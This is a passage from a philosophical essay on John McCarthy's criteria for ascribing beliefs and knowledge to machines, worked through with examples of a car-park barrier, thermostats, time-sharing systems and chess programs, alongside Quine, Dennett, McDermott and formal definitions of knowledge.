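The swapped reading predicts the barrier's behaviour perfectly, because in every state the barrier does what, under that reading, it believes will achieve its goals. There are as many swapped beliefs as original ones, and they are equally consistent and change at the same moments.

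The swap gives the barrier a false belief whenever its count is correct. It gives the barrier a true one when the sensor has missed a departing car, since the count is then 100 although there is a free space. The false beliefs aren't enough reason to reject the swap, because McCarthy says that a good predicate may ascribe false beliefs.

The swap fails because McCarthy wants beliefs about the environment to come from observations, and the swapped beliefs contradict what the sensors have signalled. On the original reading, when the hundredth car passes the entrance sensor, the barrier comes to believe that the car park is full, which fits the signals so far. On the swapped reading, the same signal makes it believe that there is now a free space. It would also believe that the car park was full on a night when every car had left and the exit sensor had signalled each departure. The false belief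 in the original reading persisted only because the dirty sensor sent no signal that could have changed it.

Cars coming in set off the entrance sensor, so a defender of the swap can't rescue it by reinterpreting the sensor's signal to mean that a car has left. The information an input line carries depends on what it is connected to, so McCarthy has to include the world W in β(W,M,B) as well as the machine. If the barrier were on a workbench with nothing attached to its input lines, we couldn't tell from its internal workings alone which reading to prefer.

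The barrier's sign would give us a second reason to reject the swap. When the sign lights up "FULL", the swapped reading implies that the barrier believes there is a free space. Anyone defending that reading must then either ascribe to the barrier a further goal of deceiving drivers or claim that it uses "FULL" to mean that there is a free space.

Observation can also mislead us about a single faulty machine. Suppose that on a day when 50 cars are inside and the count is 50, an electrician connects the two sensors the wrong way round. The count now falls when cars arrive and rises when they leave. When the last car has gone, the count reaches 100 and the barrier stays shut, although the car park is empty. We would naturally say that crossed wires have made the barrier believe the car park is full. But in this barrier, a count of 100 now goes with an empty car park. Someone could therefore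 say that the barrier has correctly observed that the car park is empty and wants to keep it that way.

McCarthy prefers predicates that apply to a family of machines, which counts against this second description, because the first one works for every barrier of the same model. The philosopher David Lewis came to a similar view about people. In *Radical interpretation* (1974), he asks how all the physical facts about a man named Karl determine what Karl believes, desires and means. In his postscripts, *Radical Interpretation PS*, he answers that the correct scheme of interpretation is whichever does best overall for Karl's kind, even if it does less well for Karl himself. If several schemes tie for best and conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. McCarthy's rule about agreement among good predicates treats machines in much the same way.

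### The cryptogram analogy

McCarthy thought that radically different but equally good ascriptions probably wouldn't exist "for systems of practical interest". He supported this by analogy with solving a cryptogram, a message in cipher. The solver guesses the type of cipher and what parts of the text mean, and finishes when she finds a cipher that would turn a plausible message into the text in front of her. She doesn't prove that her solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the cryptogram is very short. In the analogy, β corresponds to the general idea of a cipher, and B to the particular cipher used.

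McCarthy (1986), drawing on Shannon's work of 1948, explained in a letter to Dennett that a second solution is extremely improbable when the key to the cipher is substantially shorter than the information content of the message. As a rough example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but letters in ordinary English carry only about 1.5, because much of the text is predictable. The other 3.2 bits per letter help to eliminate wrong keys, so about 88/3.2 ≈ 28 letters should be enough to leave one sensible solution.

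McCarthy gave Dennett two exceptions as puzzles. One is the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing), which is close to the limit at 30 letters. He left Dennett to find the second solution, but one that works is to read "fort" (strong) for "mort" (dead), since the sentence has only one m and no f. The two solutions are otherwise the same.

Dennett makes the same argument in *Intuition Pumps*, where he calls it the cryptographer's maxim: if you can find one solution to a puzzle, you've found the only one. He adds that special circumstances can permit two (quoted on a blog in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett*, 2013).

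McCarthy told Dennett that double interpretations are rare and arise only when the problem has some symmetry. The barrier has such a symmetry because "The car park is full" and "There is a free space" are opposites, so we can exchange them everywhere without changing the rest of the description. It is harder to exchange beliefs in a machine that has more varied ones. Suppose the barrier also turns on the upstairs lights when more than 50 cars are inside, and we try to exchange its belief that there are 3 cars with its belief that there are 60. We would have to say that it wants the lights on when there are more than 50 cars, except at 60, and also when there are exactly 3. This description still predicts its behaviour, but it is plainly more complicated.

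The example also shows a limit of the analogy. If a key is as long as the message, a cryptanalyst can get any message of that length out of a cryptogram by choosing a suitable key. Goals can work like a very long key. If we may ascribe any goals we like, we can compensate for any exchange of beliefs by choosing suitable goals, however complicated the machine is. So a rich pattern of behaviour isn't enough to rule out rival ascriptions. McCarthy also needs the criteria that restrict which beliefs and goals we may ascribe, especially economy and the requirement that beliefs come in as observations.

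Another difference is that somebody wrote the message in a cryptogram, so there is a right answer to find. The closest parallel among machines is a program that stores sentences and reasons from them. McCarthy hoped that a predicate ascribing those sentences to the program as its beliefs would satisfy his criteria. He said he would be "somewhat embarassed" if someone showed that an entirely different set satisfied them equally well. The barrier stores no sentences, so we have no such answer to check against.

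### Rivals that fit all the evidence

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that rival interpretations are always available, even for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his best-known example. A translator hears a speaker of a completely unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She tests the translation "rabbit" by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether he agrees. But a second translator could use "undetached rabbit part" instead, and the speaker's answers would fit equally well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its undetached parts. Quine holds that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to discover.

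Davidson, Quine's student, applied the idea to an interpreter who builds a theory of what all of a speaker's sentences mean. He too concluded that there will always be rival interpretations and no objective way to choose between them.

The swapped barrier is a much weaker rival than these. Quine's translator records what prompts a speaker to agree to a sentence, and similar evidence would show her that the barrier's count reaches 100 after cars have come in. Carnap used a similar example against Quine, an imagined German dictionary that swaps two entries, translating *Einhorn* as "goblin" and *Kobold* as "unicorn". Neither creature exists, so a linguist can't test the entries on a real one, but she can describe a horse with one horn to a German speaker, or show him a picture, and ask which word he would use.

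Carnap's method can't show that a speaker's word means "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part", because any imaginary case that contains one also contains the other. Looking inside the speaker doesn't help much either. Quine allows only behavioural evidence, whereas McCarthy's structural approach also allows evidence about internal structure. An engineer can therefore open a barrier and find out whether it counts cars or free spaces, even if it would behave the same either way. But suppose someone claims that the barrier believes that every space contains the front half of an intact car. The count is connected with cars and with their front halves in the same way, so nothing inside the barrier can settle which belief to ascribe. Economy favours the simpler sentence. But according to Carnap, those who deny that there is a fact of the matter also let simplicity guide their choice, and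 deny only that it makes the choice right.

McCarthy's other argument for uniqueness doesn't answer Quine either. He says that if there were radically different and equally good ascriptions, we would notice "unresolvable ambiguities" in the beliefs we ascribe to our acquaintances. We probably would notice if the rival ascriptions led us to expect different things. But the rival ascriptions Quine describes all fit everything the speaker does, so they could exist indefinitely without our noticing.

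These rivals are also a problem for McCarthy's rule about agreement. When the count is 100, the predicate about front halves and our original predicate have no sentence in common. If both are reasonably good, the barrier would then have no settled beliefs. McCarthy has to exclude the odd predicate as uneconomical or treat the two sentences as different ways of stating the same belief.

A less exotic rival reading may cause more trouble in practice. Someone could say that at a count of 100, the barrier believes only that the entrance sensor has sent 100 more signals than the exit sensor since the car park was empty. This belief comes in as an observation and is true even when the exit sensor has missed a car, so on this reading the barrier made no mistake. Carnap's imaginary cases also seem to support this reading, because the count would go up if someone pushed a large enough trolley past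 the entrance sensor.

McCarthy discusses a similar problem in his notes on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say that it mistook the pellet for a fly, or that frogs simply eat dark objects. McCarthy (1990) replies that "you can have it however you like", but that describing the frog as a dark-object eater explains less than ascribing to it a desire to satisfy its hunger. By the same reasoning, the reading about signals explains less about the barrier. It doesn't explain why the limit is 100, or why the owner should clean the sensor. It also doesn't apply to a model that monitors the spaces with a camera and has no sensors at the gates, although that model also turns cars away when it believes the car park is full.

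The same notes suggest how McCarthy might have answered Quine. Dennett imagines people who use the word "glug" for the gas in their swamps, which is always methane, and concludes that there is no fact about whether the word also covers other gases that burn. McCarthy thinks the speakers need to make this distinction only if it becomes relevant to them, for example when they buy cooking stoves. Nobody at the car park ever needs to distinguish cars from the front halves of cars, but the owner does need to distinguish "The car park is full" from the sentence about signals, because only the first is false when there is a free space that the barrier won't let anyone use.

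## Ascribing no more than is needed: the thermostat

Overattribution means ascribing to a machine a mental quality, or a richer content, that its states and behaviour don't support. It is an easy mistake to make because the extra ascription need not change our predictions. If we credited the car-park barrier with opinions on parking policy, it would still lift and stay down as we predicted. McCarthy guards against overattribution in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* by being "quite liberal" about ascribing some mental quality or other to a primitive machine, but conservative in his criteria for any particular one.

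McCarthy's policy makes it easy to ascribe a first belief to a machine but requires a reason for every further one. A stricter policy would probably require most human mental qualities before ascribing any, which would have ruled out every machine of 1979 and ended the discussion. A laxer one would allow many more beliefs after the first without further reason. In his abstract, McCarthy writes that ascribing mental qualities to a machine is "sometimes correct if done conservatively".

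His criterion of economy says what counts as a reason. Suppose B1 and B2 are belief predicates for the same machine, and B2 ascribes everything that B1 does and something more:

For every s and p, B1(s,p) implies B2(s,p), but not conversely.

If B1 accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B2 accounts for, we should prefer B1.

Suppose B1 ascribes no beliefs to a stone in any state, and B2 ascribes just one, such as "It is good to lie still". The stone doesn't change or do anything, so B2 accounts for nothing that B1 misses. We should therefore prefer B1 to this B2, and to any other. The rule leaves the stone without beliefs, and McCarthy doesn't have to add a special clause about stones, life or brains.

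McCarthy claims this only for "stones that don't change and don't behave", but real stones warm up in the sun. Suppose we say a stone believes "It is sunny" when it is warm and "It is dark" when it is cold. These beliefs track a change that the empty predicate leaves out, so the rule no longer selects the empty one. The better objection is that the stone doesn't act on its supposed beliefs, so we can't use them with the principle of rationality to explain anything it does. McCarthy wants to treat changes of state as changes of belief only as far as this is reasonable, and here it doesn't seem to be.

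### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's main example is a thermostat. He chose it partly because such a simple machine makes it clear what an ascription involves, and partly to provoke people who regarded all talk of machine beliefs as intellectual sloppiness. It provoked Searle, and McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* by comparing thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only dealt with sets that had one member or none, but we still include 0 and 1 in it.

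Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees. It turns the heat on when the room falls to 19, turns it off when the room reaches 21, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is.

| Temperature of the room | What the thermostat believes | Message to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or below | "The room is too cold" | Turn on |
| Between 19 and 21 degrees | "The room is OK" | None |
| 21 degrees or above | "The room is too hot" | Turn off |

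McCarthy also ascribes one goal to it, "The room should be OK".

When the room cools to 19 degrees, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, and the furnace starts. At 21 degrees the thermostat believes that the room is too hot, and the furnace stops. The room passes 20 degrees once while warming, with the heat on, and again while cooling, with the heat off. The thermostat is in the same state both times and believes that the room is OK, so it has no opinion about whether the heat is on.

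This depends on how the thermostat works. Some thermostats keep an electrical contact closed as the temperature rises from 19 to 21 degrees, and open as it falls back to 19. Their state at 20 degrees therefore depends on whether the temperature is rising or falling, so the economy rule doesn't exclude a further belief. But the contact would stay closed if someone switched off the furnace by hand, so the belief could hardly be that the heat is on. At most, such a thermostat believes that it has called for heat.

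McCarthy says that his thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. We could ascribe to it the belief that Wellington won, whatever state it is in, but this belief would never change and would never affect the furnace. The same is true of the belief that it is a thermostat, which McCarthy refuses to ascribe in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*.

He also denies that the thermostat has beliefs about the weather. These are a little harder to exclude, because we can define them so that they change. Suppose we say that the thermostat believes "It is cold outside" whenever it believes that the room is too cold. This extra belief always comes and goes with one we have already ascribed, so it doesn't explain any message to the furnace that we couldn't explain before.

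For the same reason, it isn't useful to ascribe beliefs about beliefs to the thermostat. Whenever it believed the room was too hot, it would also believe that it believed this. The second belief would be useful only for describing a machine that could have one belief without the other, such as one that tests its own thermometer and sometimes reports that it can't tell how hot the room is. McCarthy also withholds the concept "too cold", which we would have a reason to ascribe if the machine could apply it to the cellar and the bath water as well as the room.

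The three beliefs meet McCarthy's seven criteria fairly well. They are consistent, since the thermostat never holds more than one at a time. They come from observation, and they lead to action that serves the goal. The thermostat does no reasoning that could be assessed, and it communicates only commands. McCarthy admits that the intellectual benefit is "modest", but he finds more when we consider thermostats as a class. One may measure the temperature with a metal strip that bends as it warms and another with an electronic sensor, but we can ascribe the same three beliefs to both.

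McCarthy may ascribe too few beliefs here. The thermostat wants the room to be OK and believes that it is too cold. But under the principle of rationality, this gives it no reason to start the furnace unless it also believes that the furnace will warm the room, and McCarthy doesn't ascribe that belief. In 1983 he still insists that the thermostat has "just three possible thoughts or beliefs".

McCarthy could reply that the missing belief would never change, and that the thermostat's design explains the connection between cold rooms and furnaces. But then the beliefs and the goal don't explain the message by themselves. Adding the missing belief as a fourth would complete the explanation, but it would also credit the thermostat with a belief about what furnaces do. McCarthy doesn't say how much of the explanation a belief predicate must supply to "account for" an output, so the economy rule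 doesn't settle whether the thermostat has three beliefs or four.

### When a richer description earns its place

McCarthy mentions a slightly more complex predicate, which gives the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He says it isn't clear which predicate is better, but he would ascribe beliefs about what the temperature is if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer.

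Suppose the tenants of two flats tell their landlady that their rooms are stuck at about 17 degrees. In the first flat, a previous tenant set the thermostat to 17. In the second, the thermostat is set to 20, but its thermometer reads 3 degrees too high. Both thermostats turn the heat on at 16 degrees and off at 18, and at 17 both believe that the room is OK, so the simple predicate doesn't distinguish them.

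The richer predicate does. At 17 degrees, the first thermostat believes that the temperature is 17 and should be 17. The second believes that it is 20 and should be 20. Only the second is wrong about the temperature, so the landlady should turn the dial in the first flat and replace the thermometer in the second. (She could also turn the second dial up to 23. The tenant would then be comfortable, but the thermostat would still be wrong about the temperature.)

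Someone whose thermostat works has no use for these extra beliefs, but the formal economy rule doesn't require her to drop them. If the thermostat contains a metal strip, the strip bends a little further with every small rise in temperature, and only the richer predicate distinguishes these small changes. The same problem arose with the car-park barrier when its count went from 41 to 42. In both cases, the choice of predicate depends on which differences we want to know about.

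The simple predicate is enough to explain some errors. In his reply to Searle, McCarthy imagines telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child doesn't need to know what temperature the thermostat believes the room is. She already understands fooling and thinking, and McCarthy considers this a proper use of those concepts.

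### A stuck valve and cut wires

McCarthy's house gave him a more practical example. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled when a central system let hot water flow to those areas. Another measured the water temperature in a central reservoir and turned the furnace on and off. One day it was too hot upstairs. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold.

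In fact, a stuck valve had kept a controller from turning off the water, and neither thermostat believed anything false. The plumber came once to find the trouble and again about a replacement valve.

The mental description was useful even though neither suspected belief turned out to be false. It separated faults in what the system believed from faults in what it could do, which need different repairs. A false belief would have been a reason to check a thermometer, or whatever was warming or cooling it, while a failed attempt was a reason to check the pipes.

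McCarthy sees no reason to say that the failed system knew it couldn't turn off the water, because it had no way to communicate the failure or take it into account. The household had to do that, by turning off the whole system until the house cooled and then letting both areas warm up together. McCarthy notes that the system was physically capable of doing the same, though it lacked "the knowledge or the will".

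He suggests that since plumbers were getting more expensive and microcomputers cheaper, someone might design a system that knew more about its own health. It would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. A sensor on the pipe might be enough to start with. The system would then be in one state if the water stopped and another if it kept flowing. If it called for help in the second state, we would need the extra belief to explain the call.

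McCarthy still credits a thermostat whose wires have been cut with knowing whether the room is too cold. This case is harder to fit into a conservative policy because the thermostat no longer controls anything, although its state still changes with the temperature. The ascription does help with the repair. If the thermostat knows that the room is too cold and the furnace is still off, the fault is probably in the furnace or in the connection to it.

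But a thermostat with cut wires does no more than a thermometer, and we don't usually say that a thermometer knows whether the room is too cold. McCarthy offers what he calls an "excuse", which is that we may regard the thermostat as a broken control system and not just as a set of parts. Both descriptions fit, since it contains a strip that bends in the warmth and would run a furnace if someone reconnected the wires. The thermometer would not run a furnace, because nobody built it to run anything.

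McCarthy's preference for predicates that apply to a family of machines supports him here. The predicate for working thermostats of the same model fits the damaged one too, and it would be odd to need a new one each time a wire broke. So to decide what a machine knows, we have to decide what kind of machine it is, as well as look at what it does now. McCarthy doesn't say how much damage a thermostat can suffer before it becomes just a collection of parts.

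### Cars, telephones and light switches

McCarthy holds that having beliefs isn't primarily a matter of complexity. He finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, though they are more complex than thermostats. He thinks the same may be true of a computer's basic hardware, considered without its program.

He doesn't explain why cars are difficult. A likely reason is that a car of the 1970s mostly did whatever the driver's hands and feet made it do. Cruise control is an exception, because it measures the car's speed and adjusts the engine to keep it steady. Cruise control is much simpler than the whole car, but we can easily ascribe to it the belief that the car is going too slowly and the goal of going at 60.

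In his reply to Searle, McCarthy denies holding the "pantheistic" view that all machinery believes, "including telephones, light switches and calculators". He says that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it and the beliefs satisfy axioms such as those in his 1979 paper. He adds that thermostats sometimes meet these conditions.

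The computer scientist Yoav Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, shows how one could describe a light switch in mental terms. The switch is a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will, and it does so exactly when it believes that we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham considers this description perfectly coherent, but says that it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description.

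The economy rule eliminated the stone's beliefs, but it doesn't seem to eliminate the switch's. Suppose B1 ascribes nothing to the switch, while B2 ascribes the belief "They want the light on" when it is up, the belief "They want the light off" when it is down, and the goal of giving people what they want. B2 accounts for the switch's changes of state and its output. B1 accounts for neither, so the rule gives us no reason to prefer it. The rule excludes additional claims, such as that the switch is fond of us, but it doesn't exclude the two beliefs.

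Economy excludes beliefs for both the switch and the thermostat or for neither, depending on whether a physical explanation can take their place. If B1 accounts for the switch's output once we add that the up position closes the circuit, then we can explain the thermostat's messages in the same way, by describing how its strip bends. The rule would then remove the thermostat's beliefs as well.

McCarthy's other criteria don't exclude the switch either. The beliefs ascribed to it are consistent, arrive as communications and lead to rational action, and the same beliefs can be ascribed to every switch in the house. They can also be false, for example when someone leans on the wall and presses the switch by accident.

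The condition in McCarthy's reply to Searle excludes the switch, because it requires beliefs to be the best way to express what someone knows. Applying it means comparing the mental description with non-mental ones, whereas the economy rule only compares one belief predicate with another. "Up is on and down is off" tells even a small child everything she needs to know about the switch. The thermostat meets the condition better because it can respond to something the child hasn't noticed, such as the candle, and because she may not know how it measures temperature.

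The comparison depends on what someone knows, so its result can change as people learn more. Shoham makes this point about whole sciences and about children. He cites the psychologist Jean Piaget's finding that children of about four to six say that clouds move because they follow us around, and give up such explanations as they get older. In Shoham's view, we still need mental terms for people and robots, and arguably for operating systems, because we understand their workings less well.

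The condition is about usefulness, however, and ascribing beliefs to a light switch could be legitimate but useless. To show that it isn't legitimate, McCarthy would need the sameness-of-information test. A butler who believes that you want the light on may have heard you ask for it or seen you squinting at your book, and if the bulb has gone, he will look for a lamp. The switch's belief has one usual cause and one effect. This difference seems a good reason to deny that the ascription gives the same information about the switch as about the butler. But the thermostat's beliefs don't have many more causes and effects than the switch's, so anyone who uses this argument must explain why the thermostat still passes the test.

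### Hateful terminals and flattering names

*The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* also includes examples of anthropomorphism that McCarthy doesn't defend. He writes that someone who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and bashes it is "just as silly as ever", and he doesn't support ascribing personalities to cars and boats. He doesn't object to saying that a vending machine wants another ten cents for a candy bar, which tells the customer what to do next.

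McCarthy's short account of liking helps to explain why it is a mistake to say that the terminal hates someone. He says that liking someone partly means wanting their welfare, which requires a concept of their welfare. Hating someone presumably requires a concept of harming them. An ordinary terminal that loses one user's characters will lose the next user's too, and nothing in its states or behaviour calls for ascribing a concept of harm to it.

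An angry user usually calms down and withdraws the remark, but a programmer may build the same kind of mistake into a program and keep it there for years. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about this in a paper in the newsletter of a society for artificial intelligence researchers. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, dates the paper to April 1976, the same spring that McCarthy was drafting his own.

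McDermott criticized what he called "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of what it is for. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's warning that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, himself above all. McDermott advises him to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

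We can try this on the thermostat by calling its three states G1, G2 and G3. G1 occurs at 19 degrees or below and starts the furnace. G3 occurs at 21 degrees or above and stops it. Someone who learned only this would soon guess that G1 has something to do with the room being too cold. By contrast, if a programmer explains everything that G0034 does and the explanation makes nobody think of understanding, its old name was the only reason to think that the program understood anything.

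McDermott's warning is a problem for McCarthy's claims that the beliefs we ascribe to a program will probably match its designer's intentions, and that programmers build mental qualities into their programs. The name "UNDERSTAND" is evidence only of what a researcher was trying to build, since she would probably have chosen it whether or not she succeeded. Yet she could cite either of McCarthy's claims to defend it.

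McCarthy's criteria for belief avoid this mistake, because under them whether a predicate counts as belief depends on the machine's states and behaviour, not on the names in the program. He had no comparable criteria for understanding, which he called a fundamental and difficult concept. He did little more than suggest that it involves knowing certain facts, including general laws from which one can deduce the answers to questions.

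Shoham takes up the warning. If programmers labelled parts of a machine arbitrarily, he says, they could just as well swap the labels "belief" and "commitment". He sets three conditions for using a mental label: there is a precise theory of the mental quality that corresponds to the ordinary use of the word, the part of the machine is shown to obey that theory, and the theory plays a nontrivial role in analysing or designing the machine. The light switch does not meet the last condition, and the thermostat meets it only modestly.

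Mitchell thinks that wishful mnemonics are still common, and extends the idea to what people say about finished systems. Two of her examples are IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages" and a researcher's remark that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "thought it would win" towards the end of a match. McCarthy's policy would treat these differently. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning and uses such estimates to choose its moves, so the remark corresponds to a particular state that affects what it does, much like the thermostat's belief that the room is too cold. IBM ascribes a broad ability to Watson without saying which states or behaviour support it.

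Mitchell could accept this and still object to the remark about AlphaGo. She grants that such terms may be shorthand among scientists who know better, but argues that they can mislead the public and unconsciously influence the scientists too. A listener may take "thought it would win" to mean that AlphaGo was looking forward to winning, even if the speaker ascribed no more than was needed.

Recent writers on language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made similar complaints. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises a study that used the term "evaluation awareness" for models' ability to judge, better than chance, whether a transcript came from an evaluation of a model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends terms that describe only the capacities a system has shown. For the models in that study, it would be enough to say that they "can often recognise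 transcripts of evaluations".

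## Operating systems and other programs: ascribing beliefs and knowledge

A thermostat has so few states that a three-row table can list its beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also discusses time-sharing systems, which nobody could describe this way. Computers were then so expensive that many people used the same one at once, and the time-sharing system divided the computer's time and equipment among them so that each could work as though she had her own. McCarthy notes that these systems often stayed in use for many years while people, often not the original authors, kept making small changes to them. Someone repairing one might therefore have the complete program listing and still have little idea how it worked.

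### A program that won't run

Suppose a user called Ruth complains that the system won't run her program. McCarthy suggests four possible explanations:

- The system believes that she doesn't want to run.
- It persistently believes that she has just run. Users take turns, so someone who has just had a turn has to wait.
- It believes that she has used up her quota of computer time.
- It believes that her program needs a resource that is unavailable, such as a tape drive.

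He says people can often test these hypotheses with "surprisingly little understanding" of how the program works inside, but he doesn't describe any tests. On a typical system, two tests would be enough for Ruth. During the day, while other people are using the computer, she asks it to run a tiny program that prints the date. Late at night, when nobody else is waiting, she asks it to run her original program again.

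| What the system believes | Does the date program run by day? | Does the original program run at night? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth doesn't want to run | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth has just run | No | Yes |
| Ruth has used up her quota | No | No |
| The tape drive is out of order | Yes | No |

If the system believes that Ruth doesn't want to run, perhaps because her first command got lost, either new command will correct the belief. If it believes that she has just run, it will let everyone else go first during the day, whichever program she asks for, but will run her program at night, when nobody else is waiting. If it believes that she has used up her quota for the month, it will refuse both programs. If it believes that the tape drive is out of order, it will still run the date program, which doesn't use the drive.

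Two tests with two outcomes each can separate at most four hypotheses, so these tests can't rule out a fifth. If someone had suspended Ruth's account, for example, she would get the same results as if her quota had run out. She also has to know that time-sharing systems serve users in turn and enforce quotas, but not how this one keeps its records.

She can learn from the tests what the system believes, but she has to find out separately whether those beliefs are true. The first two are false, since she does want to run and has been waiting all day. The other two might be true. If the tape drive is broken, someone should repair it, and if it is working, someone should correct the system's record.

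We can easily ascribe more to a system than these explanations need. In the first one, McCarthy ascribes to the system a belief about what Ruth wants. But a system that only records whether each user has made a request can't distinguish a user who doesn't want to run from one whose command got lost. It would be more conservative to say the system believes that Ruth has made no request. We would have a reason to mention her wants if the system sometimes asked users whether they still wanted the results of an old request.

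An operating system can believe that Ruth's program has just run without remembering what the program did or thinking that she has had her fair share. It can believe that her quota is gone without disapproving of how she used it. To believe that a tape drive is out of order, it doesn't need to know what a tape drive is. It only needs a record that makes it hold back any program that requests the drive.

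McCarthy notes that an operating system of the time might check itself every few minutes by adding up the numbers that made up its own program. It compared the total, called a check sum, with the correct one to make sure that no fault had changed the program. He lists this under introspection, which he defines as coming to have beliefs about one's own mental state. This seems too generous, because the check supports a belief about the system's program but wouldn't detect a false record of Ruth's quota, which is stored as data. His other example, a program that finds out whether it has a piece of information and asks for it if not, fits his definition better because the program has a state that depends on what it knows.

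### Chess programs and rules of logic

McCarthy complained that Dennett's chess programs had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. Such a program tries out possible moves and replies, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best score. If it rejects a move because the opponent could then take its queen, we can say it believes that the move loses the queen, since this belief corresponds to a result the program has calculated and changes what it does.

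The program's beliefs about particular moves already account for what it plays, so there is little reason to add a belief that queens are valuable, which would be the same in every position. To justify ascribing a more general belief, such as McCarthy's statement about Black's backward pawn, he says the program would need rules for deriving the statement in suitable positions, and the statement would have to guide which moves it examined. Such a program could decide to look first at moves that attack the pawn. A program that attacked backward pawns only because doing so raised its score wouldn't meet these conditions.

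General ascriptions can still be useful to an opponent. Dennett later reported hearing a chess programmer complain that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program contained no explicit statement of this. An opponent who hears this knows what to prepare for, even though she couldn't do the program's calculations herself. But we would expect a person who thought this to be able to consider reasons against it and perhaps change her mind, which the program couldn't do. Saying that the program "tends to bring its queen out early" would help the opponent just as much without suggesting that anyone could argue with the program.

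McCarthy made a similar distinction between using a rule of logic and believing it. Suppose a travel program stores the sentence "If it is Sunday, the Boston flight leaves from Terminal 2". Given that it is Sunday, the program infers by modus ponens that the flight leaves from Terminal 2. A program that always makes such inferences uses the rule perfectly well.

If the program also believed the rule, it could reason about conclusions it hadn't yet drawn. It might work out that it would know the terminal if it knew what day it was, and decide to look up the date. McCarthy says this requires "some kind of reflexion principle" as well as sentences about sentences. Such a principle roughly connects what the program can prove with what is true.

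Believing a rule also can't replace using it. If we only added modus ponens to the program's list of sentences, the program would still need a rule for drawing conclusions from the longer list. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a story about a tortoise who accepts every premise he is offered but still won't accept the conclusion. So a program can use a rule without believing it, but it must use some rule to draw conclusions from the rules it believes.

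### Checking the criteria against stored sentences

The travel program is of a kind that McCarthy first proposed in 1959, which stores sentences and decides what to do by drawing inferences from them. Its memory can also hold other kinds of data. For example, a television picture might be stored both as an array of 512 × 512 × 3 numbers, giving the strength of three colours at each point, and as a list of the objects in view. The program would also store sentences stating what the arrays and lists represent.

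We can test McCarthy's seven criteria for a good belief predicate on a program that stores sentences, because there is an obvious answer to compare them with: the program believes the sentences it stores. If the criteria favoured a very different set of beliefs, we would suspect a mistake in the criteria.

However, a program's stored sentences could differ from its beliefs. Suppose the travel program stores "The Boston flight leaves at noon", but the part that orders taxis uses a separate table, which gives the time as one o'clock. The taxis regularly arrive in time for a one o'clock flight. McCarthy's criterion of rational action favours saying that the program believes the flight leaves at one, at least when it orders taxis. The sentence about noon is not a belief if nothing the program does depends on it, even though it is stored in plain English.

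It is harder to say what the program believes besides the sentences it stores. McCarthy's criterion of obvious consequences suggests that the program believes its conclusion about Terminal 2 even before drawing it, but he doesn't say which consequences count as obvious. In the 1980s, computer scientists who studied knowledge developed a definition that avoids this question by including every consequence, obvious or not.

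### Knowledge as what a local state rules out

In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) described the prevailing view in artificial intelligence that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or if that sentence follows from other encoded sentences by suitable rules of logic. Rosenschein considered this conception very limited. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) defined a machine's knowledge by the correlation between its state and the state of its environment. Under this definition, a machine can know things without storing any sentences.

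A definition of the same kind became common in the study of distributed systems, in which computers work together by sending messages. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, found it useful for designing and analysing systems, but they don't claim it is the only correct one. They say that for some purposes we may want a narrower definition, which counts a fact as known only if it appears explicitly in a machine's database. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) built a theory on the broader definition in *Reasoning About Knowledge*.

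The definition uses two kinds of state. A component's local state contains all the information to which the component has access. A global state consists of the local states of all the components, together with the state of the environment, which means everything else that is relevant. Then:

A component knows p in global state s if and only if p is true in every possible global state where the component has the same local state as in s.

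A component knows p if p is true in every global state compatible with its local state. It can only know what is true, because the actual global state is one of these.

A global state is possible if the system could reach it. So what a component knows depends on what can go wrong. If the car-park barrier's sensors never fail, its count is 100 only when the car park is full, so at 100 the barrier knows that the car park is full. But if a dirty exit sensor can miss a car, the count can also be 100 when only 99 cars are inside. The barrier then doesn't know that the car park is full, even on a day when the sensor is clean and the count is correct.

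This makes knowledge very fragile, since almost any machine can fail somehow. In practice, what a machine knows depends on which failures the person analysing it chooses to include. An engineer can say that the barrier knows the car park is full if her model leaves out dirty sensors, but only that it believes so if her model includes them.

### Two machines and an unreliable line

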